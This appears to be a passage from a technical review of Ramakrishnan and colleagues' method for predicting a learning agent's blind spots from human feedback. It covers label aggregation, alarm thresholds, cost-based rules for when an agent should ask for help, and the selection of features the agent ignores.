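The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. They also oversample the blind spots in the training data to match the number of safe states. To choose the forest's settings, they try random combinations and score each by three-fold cross-validation, training on two thirds of the data and testing on the remaining third until each third has been the test set. They keep the combination with the highest average F1.

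An F1 score on balanced data can be misleading, because precision depends on how common blind spots are. If a classifier flags a share $r$ of blind spots and a share $f$ of safe states, its precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\alpha}{r\alpha + f(1-\alpha)}$$

A predictor that flags 90 per cent of blind spots and 5 per cent of safe states has an F1 of 0.92 if half of all states are blind spots. If only 2 per cent are, its F1 falls to 0.41, because most of the states it flags are safe.

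Ramakrishnan and colleagues also don't say whether they oversampled before or after splitting the data. If copies of one state end up in both the training and test sets, the classifier can score well by memorising that state. Intharah and colleagues cite a review of more than 20 studies on predicting premature birth whose near-perfect results fell sharply once the data were split before oversampling. In the blind-spot experiments, this overlap could have led to a poor choice of settings, but it would not have inflated the reported results, which come from comparisons with the true blind spots.

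Oversampling is probably the most dispensable part of the method. In Intharah and colleagues' tests with random forests, SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class, ranked cases no better than no resampling did, and tuning the threshold without resampling gave a better balance between the two classes. SMOTE did improve the average results of relatively simple classifiers in a benchmark of 104 datasets that they review, but that benchmark included no strong tree ensemble and no tuned threshold. These results are for tabular data, which is also the form of the states in Catcher and Flappy Bird.

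### Setting the alarm threshold

Because half of the forest's training examples are blind spots, its scores are too high for a world in which few states are blind spots. Ramakrishnan and colleagues correct for this when they choose the threshold, $t$. They set aside 30 per cent of the data before oversampling, train the final forest on the rest and score the held-out states. They then set $t$ so that the share of held-out states above it equals the prior from the Dawid-Skene algorithm. With 300 held-out states and a prior of 22 per cent, the 66 highest-scoring states would count as blind spots.

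This makes the number of alarms depend directly on the prior. If the true share of blind spots were 80 per cent and the estimate 52 per cent, as with the birds in Rhinehart and colleagues' example, even a classifier that ranked every state perfectly would miss 35 per cent of the blind spots. A prior that is too high causes needless alarms instead, which may be preferable if errors are serious.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this step calibration, but it adjusts only the cutoff. In the usual sense, a classifier is calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the states it scores at 0.3 are blind spots. The agent can raise an alarm without calibrated scores, but it needs them to judge whether the risk of an error justifies asking for help.

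There is a simple formula for correcting scores after a change in the share of blind spots. If $p$ is the score from a classifier trained on half blind spots and half safe states, the corrected score is

$$p_{\text{corr}} = \frac{p\,\alpha}{p\,\alpha + (1-p)(1-\alpha)}$$

With a prior of 0.2, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.2 and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.5. But the formula is unreliable for this kind of classifier. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) tested an equivalent correction on random forests trained on data with some examples of the common class removed. The resulting estimates of the rare class's frequency depended on the forest's settings, such as how many features each split considered. The paper recommends learning the correction from data instead.

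In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested random forests and a related method, gradient boosting, on five datasets. Random oversampling raised the average F1 from 0.530 to 0.545, but it also raised the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.052 to 0.064. SMOTE had a similar effect, and fitting a simple curve to the scores on held-out data then cut the gap from 0.061 to 0.021. Ramakrishnan and colleagues already hold out 30 per cent of their data, as Liu did, so they could add this step with little extra work. However, their held-out labels are estimates from the Dawid-Skene algorithm, so the scores would inherit any errors in those estimates.

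### How much aggregation helps

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested whether the Dawid-Skene algorithm was worth using by comparing it with two simpler approaches in Catcher. One took a majority vote for each state. The other, "all labels", skipped aggregation and gave every label to the classifier as a separate example. The rest of the method was the same. They used only feedback with mismatch noise, which simple rules handle worst, and ran each comparison 25 times with different numbers of labels. They calculated F1 scores on the states in the feedback, giving more weight to those the agent visits often.

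The Dawid-Skene algorithm did much better than majority vote or using all labels when mismatches were at random states, whether the oracle was strict or lenient. Majority vote labelled most states safe because acceptable labels were much more common. Using all labels gave a poor estimate of the prior because the share of error labels is not the share of blind spots. In the worked example with a prior of 20 per cent and a $q$ of 10 per cent, only 2 per cent of labels are errors, so a threshold based on that figure would flag a tenth as many states as it should.

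Demonstrations lowered the scores of all three approaches. With a strict oracle, the Dawid-Skene algorithm still did well compared with the others. With a lenient oracle, it could not fully separate the many harmless mismatches from real errors and only matched the majority vote, though both beat using all labels. The trends were similar in Flappy Bird.

Evidence from crowdsourcing also suggests that the advantage depends on the kind of noise. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who each mislabelled items at some rate. With three to seven votes per item, the Dawid-Skene algorithm recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. The lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. Blind-spot labels have an extreme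 form of this asymmetry, since most of the labels for a blind spot may be "acceptable".

*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) uses a majority vote and cites earlier studies in which majority voting beat the Dawid-Skene algorithm with 10 to 20 fairly accurate annotators. That finding doesn't carry over to blind spots that are usually harmless, because most of their labels point to the wrong answer. It is more relevant when the agent's action is wrong in most of the situations a state covers, since a simple vote would then be enough.

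### Results by type of feedback

Ramakrishnan and colleagues then varied the feedback, using the Dawid-Skene algorithm throughout. The table gives the F1 scores in Catcher. "Seen" states are those in the feedback, and "unseen" states are those the classifier had to generalise to.

| Feedback | Strict oracle, seen | Strict oracle, unseen | Lenient oracle, seen | Lenient oracle, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
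| Judgements at random states | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Mismatches at random states | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Reviewed demonstrations | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

With a strict oracle, labels at random states produced an almost perfect predictor, even for unseen states. The labels covered all parts of the game evenly, so the algorithm could recover both the prior and the confusion matrix. Mismatches worked as well as judgements because nearly every mismatch with a strict oracle is a real error.

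The F1 score was 0.461 for corrections, compared with 0.994 for judgements at random states. A predictor would score 0.461 if, for example, it found 46 per cent of the blind spots and 46 per cent of its alarms were correct. The score was hardly better for states the predictor had already seen, so generalising to new states was not the main difficulty. Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute the lower score to correlation between the states visited along a route.

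The route to a state also affects which version of it the oracle labels. Suppose the paddle is directly under a fruit. The agent's state is the same for good and bad fruits, so this state is a blind spot. But a strict oracle steers the agent away from bad fruits early, so the agent ends up directly under only good ones. The state can then collect thirty acceptable labels, but the formula that puts the remaining risk at 1 per cent no longer holds, because the labels are not a random sample of the situations that share the state. The same happens in demonstrations, which explains why all three realistic kinds of feedback scored about the same with a strict oracle.

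A lenient oracle left fewer blind spots to learn from, and the scores for random states fell. Mismatches scored higher than judgements on unseen states (0.833 against 0.700). Ramakrishnan and colleagues don't explain this gap, but one possible reason is that mismatches provide more error labels around the few dangerous states.

Corrections were the only feedback that worked better with a lenient oracle. On unseen states, they scored 0.520, compared with 0.152 for reviewed demonstrations, because late corrections provide labels near the bad fruits and demonstrations do not.

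Reviewed demonstrations did worse than unreviewed ones, which scored 0.274. The review left so few error labels that the estimate of the prior, and the threshold based on it, were inaccurate.

With the lenient oracle, the classifier scored higher on unseen states than on seen ones for both kinds of demonstration, which is unusual. This is probably because the demonstrator avoided the areas with the most blind spots, leaving them among the unseen states. Where blind spots are more common, a larger share of the alarms will be correct even if the classifier is no better at telling the two classes apart.

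## Asking for help where a blind spot is predicted

An F1 score counts every state it covers, but an agent gets into trouble only in the states it actually reaches. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore also tested their predictors in play, with an oracle on call. The agent follows its simulator policy in the "real" game and checks the predictor's score in each state. If the score passes the threshold $t$, the agent asks the oracle for the best action, takes it and then returns to its own policy:

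$$a = \begin{cases} \pi_{real}(s_{real}) & \text{if } C(s_{sim}) > t \\ \pi_{sim}(s_{sim}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They compared this agent with one that never asks and one that always asks. Always asking earns the most reward, because the oracle plays perfectly and asking carries no penalty, but then the oracle does the whole task. The table gives the results for Flappy Bird.

| Agent | Strict oracle, reward | Strict oracle, states with a question | Lenient oracle, reward | Lenient oracle, states with a question |
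|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

With corrections from a lenient oracle, the agent asked in 14 per cent of states and closed 58 per cent of the gap between never asking and always asking. That is a good result for so few questions, but the agent still lost far more reward than it earned.

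The agent did worse with reviewed demonstrations from the lenient oracle than with no help. As in Catcher, the review marks the start of a dangerous approach as safe, in this case the approach to a copper pipe. The agent then doesn't ask for help there, flies high and reaches states for which it has no labels. This explains why the predictor was useless, but not why the agent did worse than one that never asks. The few answers it got may have kept the bird in play longer and exposed it to more penalties. The difference could also be chance, since the table gives no margins of error.

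In Catcher, when the oracle was lenient, the agent trained on demonstrations without a review earned more reward than the agent trained on corrections, despite much lower F1 scores. False alarms made it ask for help while it was still far from a bad fruit, and the oracle told it to move away. The corrections agent asked less often, but it had no warning when a game started near a bad fruit.

### Imperfect oracles and imperfect policies

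These experiments assumed that the demonstrator always takes the best action and that the agent has learned the best policy for the simulator. In their 2020 article, Ramakrishnan and colleagues relaxed both assumptions in Catcher, using demonstrations with a budget of 50,000 labels. The imperfect demonstrator chose at random among the acceptable actions, and the imperfect agent had trained only briefly.

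| Oracle | Agent's policy | Labelling accuracy | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Reward | States with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Best | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 28.8% |
| Imperfect | Best | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15.4% |
| Best | Imperfect | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51.2% |
| Imperfect | Imperfect | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9.0% |

Labelling accuracy is the share of states that the Dawid-Skene algorithm sorted correctly into safe states and blind spots. It almost doubled when an imperfect, less predictable oracle replaced the perfect one. With the perfect oracle, the algorithm had grouped many safe states with the blind spots. An imperfect oracle sometimes acts differently from the agent in every part of the game, but does so more often in blind spots, so the algorithm's two groups match the safe states and the blind spots. This requires many labels.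 With few, the imperfect oracle led to lower accuracy than the perfect one.

The classifier's AUC, or area under the curve, also improved, from 0.6 to 0.96. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen blind spot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe state, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Yet the reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The algorithm had underestimated the prior, which made the threshold wrong, so the agent raised too few alarms. More labels made this worse, because they increased the algorithm's confidence in its labels while its estimate of the prior stayed too low. The ranking was still good. When the researchers supplied the true prior, the agent trained on imperfect demonstrations earned much more than the one trained on perfect demonstrations.

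Better classification therefore does not always make the agent behave more safely. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, but the agent's decision to ask for help does. With perfect demonstrations, the predictor was poor, but its errors were mostly false alarms, which carried no penalty in this experiment.

An imperfect policy also made the agent more cautious, because the extra mismatches in safe states led it to ask for help in half of all states. But some of the high reward may be a quirk of the game. An agent that chases fruit poorly also catches less of the bad fruit, so it loses less when nobody helps it.

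Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that relaxing both assumptions improved performance over relaxing either alone. The table supports this for labelling accuracy but not for reward, which was 17.7 with both relaxed and 53.9 with only the policy relaxed. However, the agent with the lower reward asked far fewer questions, and a fair comparison would have to count questions against reward. Each extra percentage point of questions came with about 4.1 points of reward between the two rows with the best policy, but only 0.9 between the two rows with the imperfect policy.

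Their remedy for the low prior is to mix both kinds of demonstration. The agent uses a third of its label budget for perfect demonstrations, which serve only to estimate the prior, and the rest for imperfect demonstrations, which it uses to label states and train the classifier. This earned much more than imperfect demonstrations alone. But it works because perfect demonstrations make the agent overestimate the prior, and so err on the side of caution, rather than because they make the estimate accurate. It also requires someone who can demonstrate the best action on request.

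A similar gap between prediction and behaviour appears in recent work on language-model agents. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic that predicted an agent's failures with an AUC of 0.94. When the critic expected a failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, this cut one agent's success rate from 64 per cent to 38.5 per cent at best. If $p$ is the share of tasks that the agent would fail on its own, $r$ the share of those failures that stepping in repairs, and $d$ the share of would-be successes that it ruins, the change in the success rate is

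$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

Stepping in helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, $r$ was about 12 per cent and $d$ about 56 per cent, so stepping in could help only an agent that failed more than 82 per cent of the time. The agent in the pilot failed 89 per cent of the time, and stepping in improved its results slightly.

In the blind-spot experiments, the oracle always supplies the best action, so asking can do almost no harm and $d$ is close to zero. The reward therefore does not penalize needless questions. If a real helper misread the situation or answered late, false alarms would do more harm than they do in these experiments.

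### Filling in the states that feedback misses

Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimate a transition model $\hat T(s, a, s')$ from the correction data to copy error labels forward into the dangerous states that corrections miss. The model gives the probability that action $a$ in agent state $s$ leads to agent state $s'$. A variant could copy the labels further ahead, reducing their weight at each step.

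The agent never took the action that the oracle blocked, so data on what follows that action must come from elsewhere. In Catcher, they can come from the good fruits, which the agent can't tell from bad ones. Nobody stops the agent from moving under a good fruit, so it has seen how the paddle and fruit move in these states. The representation that causes the blind spot therefore does no harm here. This would work less well if the hidden feature also affected what happens next, for instance if ambulances moved differently from white cars. The researchers suggest using transitions from the simulator when real data are scarce, but these have the same weakness.

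The Dawid-Skene algorithm treats every error label from corrections as true, so a single wrongly copied label makes it classify a safe state as a blind spot with certainty. This is a reason to copy labels only a few steps ahead.

In Flappy Bird, an agent trained on ordinary corrections asked for help in about 15 per cent of states. It did much better than an agent that never asked, but still fell well short of one that always asked. Copying the labels forward brought the trained agent's reward closer to the maximum.

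The second improvement adds corrections to existing demonstrations. The researchers kept a fixed set of demonstration labels, 250 in Catcher and 1,000 in Flappy Bird, and added more and more labels from corrections. In Catcher they also copied the error labels forward. The F1 score on seen states rose considerably, and the reward improved in both games. They compared the combination with demonstrations alone, so the results don't show whether demonstrations still help once the agent has enough corrections. The combination is more likely to be useful to a developer who already has demonstrations and can arrange a short session in which someone watches the agent.

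### When a question is worth its cost

The method sets its threshold from the prior, without considering how harmful an error is or how burdensome a question is. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that the threshold could be lower where an error is worse than a question, but they leave this trade-off to later work.

The basic rule is simple. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's action is unacceptable in the present situation, $C_{err}$ the average cost of such an error, and $C_{ask}$ the cost of a question. If the oracle's answer is always acceptable, acting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{err}$ and asking costs $C_{ask}$. The agent should ask when

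$$p\,C_{err} > C_{ask} \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C_{ask}}{C_{err}}$$

If the penalty is 100 for an error and 1 for a question, the agent should ask when the risk of an error exceeds 1 per cent. The threshold can be much higher. For a language model that moderates online content, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) puts the penalty for a human review at about 64 per cent of the penalty for a mistake, so a review is worthwhile only if the model is more than about 64 per cent likely to be wrong.

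The rule needs a calibrated $p$. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that the rule minimises expected cost when the estimate is correct, and that a constant bias in either direction raises the cost. For example, an agent that estimates a risk of 0.9 per cent when the true risk is 1.9 per cent will act at an expected cost of 1.9 instead of asking at a cost of 1.

The blind-spot predictor doesn't estimate this $p$, even when its scores are calibrated. It estimates the probability that a state is a blind spot, however rarely the agent's action is unacceptable there. "Large white vehicle" is a blind spot with certainty, but if only one such vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, the risk of an error is 0.1 per cent each time. The two probabilities are related by

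$$p = P(\text{blind spot}) \times q$$

where $q$ is again the share of a blind spot's situations in which the agent errs. If driving on in front of an ambulance cost 100 and a question cost 1, it would be cheaper never to ask about white vehicles. If the error cost 10,000, the agent should ask about every one of them.

The Dawid-Skene algorithm estimates $q$ for feedback without mismatch noise, so it could supply both factors. With the earlier values of 20 per cent for the prior and 10 per cent for $q$, a state with seven acceptable labels and no unacceptable ones has a 10.7 per cent probability of being a blind spot. The risk of an error is 1.07 per cent, so the agent should ask for help. An eighth acceptable label lowers the risk to 0.97 per cent, and the agent should act. However, the algorithm uses one $q$ for all blind spots, so it would overestimate the risk where danger is rare, as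 with ambulances, and underestimate it where most situations are dangerous.

Calibration is hard to check at such low risks. Among 1,000 held-out situations with a true risk of 1 per cent, 10 errors are expected, but chance could easily produce anywhere from 4 to 16. Each kind of situation must also appear as often in the test as it will in use, which corrections and demonstrations do not guarantee. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled successes and failures to make a final adjustment to a robot's estimate of its own success before that estimate triggers a hand-off to an expert. A blind-spot predictor would need a similar adjustment, with labels for the agent's actions instead of its states.

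The costs need as much care as the probability. A single $C_{err}$ treats all unacceptable actions alike, although some lose far more Q-value than others. A more exact rule would compare the cost of a question with the expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q^{*}(s, a^{*}) - Q^{*}(s, a)\,\right] > C_{ask}$$

The labels record only whether the loss passed the oracle's cutoff, so they do not contain enough information for this.

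Asking for help can also have drawbacks besides the helper's effort. In the model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), the agent pays a fee to submit a question, another when the answer arrives, and a further cost for every period it waits. If the submission fee is small, the best policy is to ask at once and keep looking for the answer while it waits. A car can't always wait for an answer, because the ambulance may be only seconds away. It would have to ask early or slow down first.

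The simple rule also considers only one decision at a time. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) extends it to an agent that can ask at any step of a task. Such an agent may do better to continue for a while, because the next steps can reveal whether it needs help. Shaikh proves that the best policy still has a threshold, which changes from step to step, and that errors in the agent's estimate of its own success limit how well the rule can do. If the helper can be wrong, the risk must be higher before asking is worthwhile.

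Small risks also add up. An agent that takes 100 decisions with a 0.9 per cent risk of error each never reaches the 1 per cent threshold, but it has a 60 per cent chance of making at least one error. That is acceptable if the loss from each error really is 100 and the agent can carry on afterwards. For errors the agent cannot recover from, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) proposes maximising the product of the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead. The aim is for the agent to become nearly as safe as its mentor while asking for help less and less often.

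### Do learned help requests follow the rule?

Recent tests suggest that the rule is easy to follow and that the probability is the difficult part. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models prediction tasks, such as loan approval, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. They then asked each model whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. The accuracy at which a model became more likely to act than to ask ranged from 53 per cent to over 100 per cent, so some models mostly asked even when they were almost certain to be right.

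When the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for asking a question, the right threshold was an accuracy of 75 per cent. Stating the penalty for an error barely helped one small model, whose share of correct decisions rose from 62.0 to 63.9 per cent. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it made almost no mistakes, even on a new type of task. But when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually too high, and its decisions were correct about 84 per cent of the time, but only 48 to 68 per cent of the time at the fourfold ratio.

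Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, found a similar weakness in six open models that process images and text. After a simulated robot arm failed at a task, the model had to choose a repair or ask a simulated person, who named the true cause 80 per cent of the time. A correct repair carried a penalty of 1, a wrong one added 10, and a question carried a penalty of 3. With these penalties, a model should ask if its own diagnosis is less than 59 per cent likely to be right. If the penalty for a question is 1, the threshold rises to 82 per cent, and if it is 10, the model should never ask.

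None of the models adjusted properly to the price. Three asked for help on every or nearly every attempt, even at a price of 10, while another asked in only 19 to 29 per cent of cases. One model gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp, and another always gave 100. Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend on measured accuracy and stated costs, not the model's own confidence.

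*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a system for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. The system estimates whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then executes it, asks about it or refuses it, depending on which has the lowest expected penalty. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one, and 1 for asking about a clear one. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should ask once the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 1 in 19, or about 5 per cent, and refuse once it exceeds 60 per cent.

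On household instructions, the system's average penalty per decision was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a plain prompt, a prompt that stated the penalties and an agent with no safeguard. The system carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. In two new settings, without refitting, its average penalty was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons and never significantly higher. The tests covered only decisions about written instructions and did not involve a robot.

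Derner also found that a calibrated estimate can be too coarse for the rule. One version based its estimate only on how often a model gave the same answer in ten attempts. The answers were often unanimous, so very different instructions received the same probability. For two of the six model set-ups, this version never carried out a clear instruction. A blind-spot predictor could have the same problem if it gave most states one of a few scores, because a small change in the costs would then switch the agent from never asking to asking nearly everywhere.

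Learning when to ask for help is hardest when the agent has to do it before meeting the new situations. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, with a penalty for every step under an expert's control. The agents had mastered their training tasks but had no access to the expert or the test tasks while learning when to ask. No method came first in more than 3 environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen frequency beat more sophisticated methods in several. A policy that had trained with the expert on the test tasks did far better in many environments, which favours collecting feedback from the real world, as the blind-spot method does. That policy usually worked best when it received the raw observations, which suggests that an agent's internal features are a poor guide to when it needs help.

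Another approach is to learn directly from the results of past requests. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to decide when to ask for help, using records of how much earlier interventions had helped and how much progress the robot had made alone. In live missions with human supervisors, the robot explored more efficiently and sent fewer unnecessary alerts. Novices got better support, and experts did no worse. The policy learns when help is likely to improve the outcome. The risk of an error isn't enough to predict this, because the supervisor may be busy or have no better idea of what to do.

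## Finding the features that the agent learned to ignore

The 2018 predictor works only with the features that the agent already uses. In the 2019 paper, the agent can perceive features that it doesn't use, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues search for the ones that affect what people do before predicting blind spots.

Let $F = \{f_1, \dots, f_n\}$ be the full list of features the agent can perceive. After training in the simulator, the agent uses only a subset of them, $F_a$. People also act on some subset of $F$, which nobody can observe directly, so the method estimates it from demonstrations. The estimate is $\hat F_h$. The missing features, $\hat F_m$, are those in $\hat F_h$ that help explain people's actions even when $F_a$ is already known. The blind-spot predictor then uses

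$$\hat F^{*} = F_a \cup \hat F_m, \qquad \hat F_m \subseteq \hat F_h$$

The predictor does not get all of $F$, because $F$ contains distractor features and redundant features. Distractor features, such as the colour of trees, differ between simulation and reality without affecting the right action. Redundant features repeat what the agent already knows. Suppose that the agent measures the distance to the car ahead with a proximity sensor, and that $F$ also includes a car detector that uses camera images. The detector helps to predict when a person will brake, so it looks like something the agent lacks, although the proximity sensor already gives the agent the same information.

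Either kind would cause false alarms, because the next step of the method treats a missing feature as a sign that the agent may be wrong.

### The algorithm

1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the person's action from all the features in $F$, using the demonstrations. For each action, this model adds up the weights of the features present and turns the sums into probabilities. Training a model to copy recorded actions in this way is known as behaviour cloning.
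2. Keep the features with a non-zero weight. These form $\hat F_h$.
3. Join $\hat F_h$ to $F_a$ and measure how accurately a model with the joint set predicts the demonstrated actions.
4. Leave out each human-only feature in turn, retrain the model and measure its accuracy again. Find the feature whose removal leaves the highest accuracy, and drop it if that accuracy is no worse than in step 3. Break ties at random.
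5. Repeat step 4 until no feature can go without a loss of accuracy. The human-only features that remain form $\hat F_m$.

The first two steps remove distractors. Trees may be green in the simulator and red on the road, but their colour does not help predict whether a driver brakes. Ordinary logistic regression gives nearly every feature a nonzero weight, so these steps work only if the fitting procedure pushes weak weights to exactly zero. An L1 penalty, which penalises the total size of the weights, does this.

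The other steps remove redundant features. The agent's own features always stay, so a human-only feature survives only if it adds something to them.

Here is an invented example. The agent uses its lane and the distance from the proximity sensor. $F$ also contains the camera-based car detector, a detector for flashing lights, a siren detector and the colour of the trees. The regression gives tree colour a weight of zero and keeps the three detectors. With the joint set, the model predicts 94 per cent of the demonstrated actions.

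| Round | Accuracy without car detector | Accuracy without flashing lights | Accuracy without siren | Feature dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 94% | Car detector (random choice) |
| 2 | – | 94% | 94% | Siren (random choice) |
| 3 | – | 88% | – | None |

The car detector is dropped because the proximity sensor provides the same information. Flashing lights and sirens always occur together in these demonstrations, so the model can lose one of them but not both. In the third round, dropping the lights as well would leave the model unable to predict that the driver pulls over for ambulances, which are present in 6 per cent of the states. The result is $\hat F_m = \{\text{flashing lights}\}$.

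The random choice in the second round could matter on the road. If the algorithm had kept the siren instead, the predictor would miss an ambulance that drives with its lights on and its siren off. Two features that are interchangeable in the demonstrations may not be interchangeable elsewhere, so it could be safer to keep both when they tie.

### Why novelty detection is not enough

Flagging every state that looks unlike the simulator requires no demonstrations, but it can raise false alarms and miss dangerous states. As *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, an unusual observation may be harmless and a familiar one may come just before a failure. If every real road has red trees and the simulator had only green ones, a detector that uses tree colour will flag every real state. If the only dangerous states are the 2 per cent that involve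 an ambulance, 98 per cent of the alarms are false.

Table colour causes the same problem for robot arms. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a series of demonstrations in which the table's colour changed. A detector for such changes soon raised an alarm, both on the raw camera images and on the internal features of a policy trained in the standard way.

Irrelevant features can make unfamiliar images much harder to detect. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested four image classifiers with a common novelty score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. When they limited the score to the most useful combinations of features, its AUC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to find those combinations, and the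 best combinations for one set of unfamiliar images made other sets harder to detect.

Novelty scores can miss real differences too. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features marked dogs as new. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because telling aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart doesn't require the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

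Demonstrations provide information that the training data lack. For example, red trees and ambulances are equally new to the car, but a competent driver changes behaviour only for ambulances.

### The two test domains

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in a new version of Catcher and in a driving game. Every feature is on or off. In Catcher, each fruit colour and each fruit size has 19 features, one for every position of the paddle relative to the fruit from −9 to +9. A red fruit four units away turns on "red, +4". Another 20 features describe textures, which differ between the simulator and the real game but don't affect which action is right.

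The agent ignores size, which never varied in its simulator. The demonstrator saw only blue fruits, some large and some small. In the real game the agent's blind spots are large blue fruits, and the demonstrator's are small red ones.

In the driving game, the agent travels along a three-lane highway and can move left, move right or stay in its lane. Five features describe its lane, and 27 describe the closest cars, with nine for its own lane and nine for each adjacent lane. Trucks and ambulances have 27 features each, and trees have 20 distractor features, for a total of 106. The simulator contains cars and trucks but no ambulances. The agent has blind spots near ambulances, while the human has them near trucks.

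To find out whether the feature step was necessary, the researchers built a version without it and gave the blind-spot predictor all of $F$. The trees were green in the simulator and red in both the demonstrations and the real world. The predictor associated red trees with the agent's blind spots, and since every real state had red trees, the system always handed control to the human and earned no more than the human did alone. The textures in Catcher had the same effect. With the feature step and enough demonstrations, the system earned about as much in both games as a hand-off policy trained directly in the real world.

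The comparison shows that some feature selection is essential, but is a fairly easy test of this particular method. Red trees were present in every demonstrated state, so their presence could not help predict any action. A distractor that happened to coincide with the person's choices would be harder to remove.

The simulated human in Catcher was also a good match for the regression. Its policy came from linear Q-learning, which scores each action with a weighted sum of features and picks the action with the highest score. A logistic regression's most likely action is determined in the same way, so the regression can in principle copy this policy exactly, but it is unlikely to fit real people's behaviour as well.

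### How a relevant feature can get lost

Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that dropping features one at a time can fail when features matter as a group, although enough features survived in their experiments for the system to perform well. The regression can also miss such features. Suppose that the person can see the "mode" in a grid like Bleile's, where the mode reverses every action. If both modes are equally common and the goal is equally often on the left and on the right, neither the mode nor the goal's position alone helps predict which button the person will press, but together they determine it. A logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so it gives both a weight of zero.

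A combined feature, such as "goal on the left and controls reversed", would solve this. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest using an existing method to add such combinations to $F$. The driving game already has some combined features, since each vehicle feature pairs a type of vehicle with a lane.

Another reason the agent can learn to ignore rare hazards is that step 4 compares each new accuracy with the initial one, not with the latest. Dropping a useless feature can raise the accuracy on held-out data, say from 90 to 92 per cent. If the ambulance feature affects only 1 per cent of the demonstrated actions, dropping it next lowers the accuracy to 91 per cent. That is still above the initial 90, so step 4 accepts the removal. Comparing with the latest accuracy would prevent this, but a feature that matters in very few demonstrations could still be dropped because its effect is too small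 to distinguish from noise.

The method can't find a feature that is absent from $F$. If a driver pulls over because of a siren and the car has no microphone, the method treats the driver's action as an error or attributes it to something else. A correlated feature can serve as a substitute, for example if the car can detect other vehicles pulling over. The method also assumes that every feature that matters is either in $F_a$ or used by people. If neither the simulator nor the demonstrations include black ice, the algorithm won't identify it.

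### When demonstrations leave the reason unclear

The regression finds features that predict what people do, but these may not be the reasons they do it. In *CIVIL* (2025), Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues describe a robot learning to pick up a coffee cup. If the cup is always next to a bowl, the robot can't tell whether the person is reaching for the cup or for a spot beside the bowl. Some robots trained with existing methods learned to focus on the bowl and could not make coffee once it was gone. Dai and colleagues let teachers attach markers to the relevant objects and explain in words what they were paying attention to. The robot needed these hints only during training, and it learned the task better than with the alternatives for the same amount of teaching time.

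People may also care about something that their demonstrations do not show. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and so passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot could conclude that the laptop doesn't matter. In their model, the probability that a person demonstrates a route $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

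Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total value of feature $i$ along the route, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently they attended to it. If $\beta_i$ is close to zero, any value of $\theta_i$ fits the demonstrations equally well. The 2019 regression would probably give such a feature little or no weight, so a feature missing from $\hat F_m$ may still be important.

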